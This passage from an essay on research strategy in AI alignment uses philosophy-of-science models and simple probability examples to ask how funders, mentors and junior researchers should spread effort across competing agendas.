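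Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies. Some researchers can keep exploring an option that looks worse, or the whole field can demand more data before dropping one. Either way, everyone can still use all the evidence. In alignment, a theorist would read everything Christiano publishes and sometimes keep working on theory anyway. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some participants only want to win others over. Groups with more connections did better in that model, which matters in a field where companies publish research on the safety of their own products.

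Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argue that Kitcher's and Strevens's models fit races to one definite answer, such as the structure of DNA, but that scientists more often build on each other's results. To model this kind of research, they simulate scientists moving over a landscape where each point is an approach to a topic and its height is how significant the results would be. "Followers" favor approaches that others have tried, while "mavericks" avoid them. Groups of only followers did worse than groups of scientists who ignored each other, and groups of only mavericks did far better than either. In mixed groups, the mavericks also made the followers more productive.

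Alignment is partly a race and partly this kind of exploration, because a good interpretability tool can help several other agendas. But the simulated scientists can tell how significant their current approach is and whether their last one was better, whereas a maverick in alignment may spend years on an approach of little significance without knowing it.

### Funders, mentors and fellowships

Newcomers can work only on agendas that someone will fund and, usually, supervise. Suppose a funder can make four grants. If it ranks proposals by how likely their agenda is to be right, it will fund A four times. If it instead considers how much each grant would add to those already made, it will divide the four grants between A and B in one of the two best splits. Four funders with one grant each can still all fund A if they rank proposals by likelihood alone. To avoid this, they need either different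 opinions about the agendas or a list of what the others have funded.

Grants can also start cascades. A newcomer may take a grant as evidence that an agenda is good, when the funder relied partly on how many capable people wanted to work on it. Each then treats the other's decision as independent evidence. A funder could reduce this by asking applicants and reviewers what they would believe without deferring to others, and by saying when it made a grant only to keep a neglected idea alive.

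Mentors pass on their agendas more directly, since fellowship mentors usually want fellows to work on the mentor's own agenda, according to the essay on 75 fellows. Suppose agenda A has six mentors and agenda B has four, and A has slightly more money, so each of its mentors trains three new mentors while each of B's trains two. A's share of all mentors rises from 60 to 67 per cent, and to 73 per cent after another round, though nobody has learned anything new about either agenda. An agenda may also attract more mentors because it is better, so its size alone doesn't prove that the field has made a mistake.

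A newcomer who wants to correct for crowding needs a rough idea of how many people work on each agenda. Kitcher thinks scientists can often sense, without exact numbers, that a method has too many or too few people. The newcomer could start with organisations' staff pages and fellowships' lists of mentors. Her estimate will depend on how she divides the field, because interpretability looks crowded as one agenda but less so if she counts probes and sparse autoencoders separately.

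Projects are best grouped by what would make them fail. Reverse-engineering a language model and testing it from the outside are very different jobs, but both depend on dangerous systems being somewhat like current ones. Many of the experts McLean interviewed expected this resemblance, and many thought the field had relied too much on theory. They may well be right, but if everyone acted on those opinions, nobody would be preparing for the possibility that they are wrong. The interviews also gathered opinions about where people should work, so they don't show how many people work in each area.

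Nanda thinks nearly everyone with an idea for an agenda should get funding. That looks more sensible from this point of view, because no one person's judgment then decides which agendas the field tries. Funders still have to reject some ideas, because a pointless agenda takes up people who could have done something useful elsewhere.

### When a field should concentrate

Dividing a small field can leave every agenda with too few people. In the example with four researchers, it is worth putting someone on B only because each person has a good chance of success, so a fourth person on A would add little. If AGI is close, each person has less time and so a smaller chance of success. If that chance is 10 per cent, four people on A succeed 20.6 per cent of the time, compared with 19.3 per cent for a three-to-one split.

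The next table again assumes a 60 per cent chance that A is right and a 30 per cent chance that B is right. It shows how large the field must be before it gains from having someone work on B.

| Each person's chance of success on the right agenda | Smallest field that should divide |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3 people |
| 20% | 5 people |
| 10% | 8 people |
| 1% | 70 people |

There is therefore a good case for concentrating on one agenda if the field is very small, the problem is extremely hard, one agenda is far more promising than the rest, or people on the same agenda help each other so much that a large team achieves more than its members would separately. For example, if four people each have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding when their agenda is right, all of them should work on A if it is more than eight times as likely to be right as B.

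The alignment field is now larger than most of these thresholds. Anthropic recruited 28 safety researchers just to propose methods for its August 2026 study. But someone who thinks each researcher has much less than a 1 per cent chance of solving the problem, as a follower of Soares might, could still reasonably want everyone to work on the best agenda.

Time pressure can also be a reason to divide people between agendas. A field with plenty of time can put all four people on A and, if they fail, move them all to B. In the original example, that would succeed 84 per cent of the time. If there is time for only one attempt, the field has to try both at once or never try B. A deadline therefore tends to favour concentration if it mainly makes each person less likely to succeed, and division if it mainly rules out a second attempt.

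### Juniors who work inside one agenda first

Junior researchers have a separate reason to join an established agenda, which is to develop the judgment they need to compare agendas. One essay argued that alignment researchers should spend more effort examining the foundations of rival agendas, because experiments won't weed out the bad ones as they do in ordinary science. It suggested competitions to find flaws in an agenda's theory of change, and conferences where researchers would question their own assumptions. A commenter agreed that this was valuable but didn't feel ready to do it. The commenter pointed out that biology students start with routine lab work on someone else's project, then direct particular experiments, then run whole projects, and usually can't judge which research programmes are worthwhile until later. The commenter thought that newcomers to alignment should also work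 within one or more agendas before comparing them or starting their own.

This is sound advice for most people, even if it adds to the crowding for a while. A junior who works alone on B will have far less than a 50 per cent chance of success. As the fourth person on A, with good supervision, she would add 3.75 percentage points to the field's chance. Alone on B, she would add 30 per cent of her own chance of success, so she would need at least a 12.5 per cent chance to match that. If working without a mentor makes her less than a quarter as productive, she would do more good on A.

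But the answer can change as she learns. If two years of supervised work raised her chance of succeeding alone on B to 25 per cent, moving to B would add 7.5 points, twice what she would add by staying on A. By then, though, most of her colleagues, references and job offers will probably come from A, and she may have stopped checking how many people work on B.
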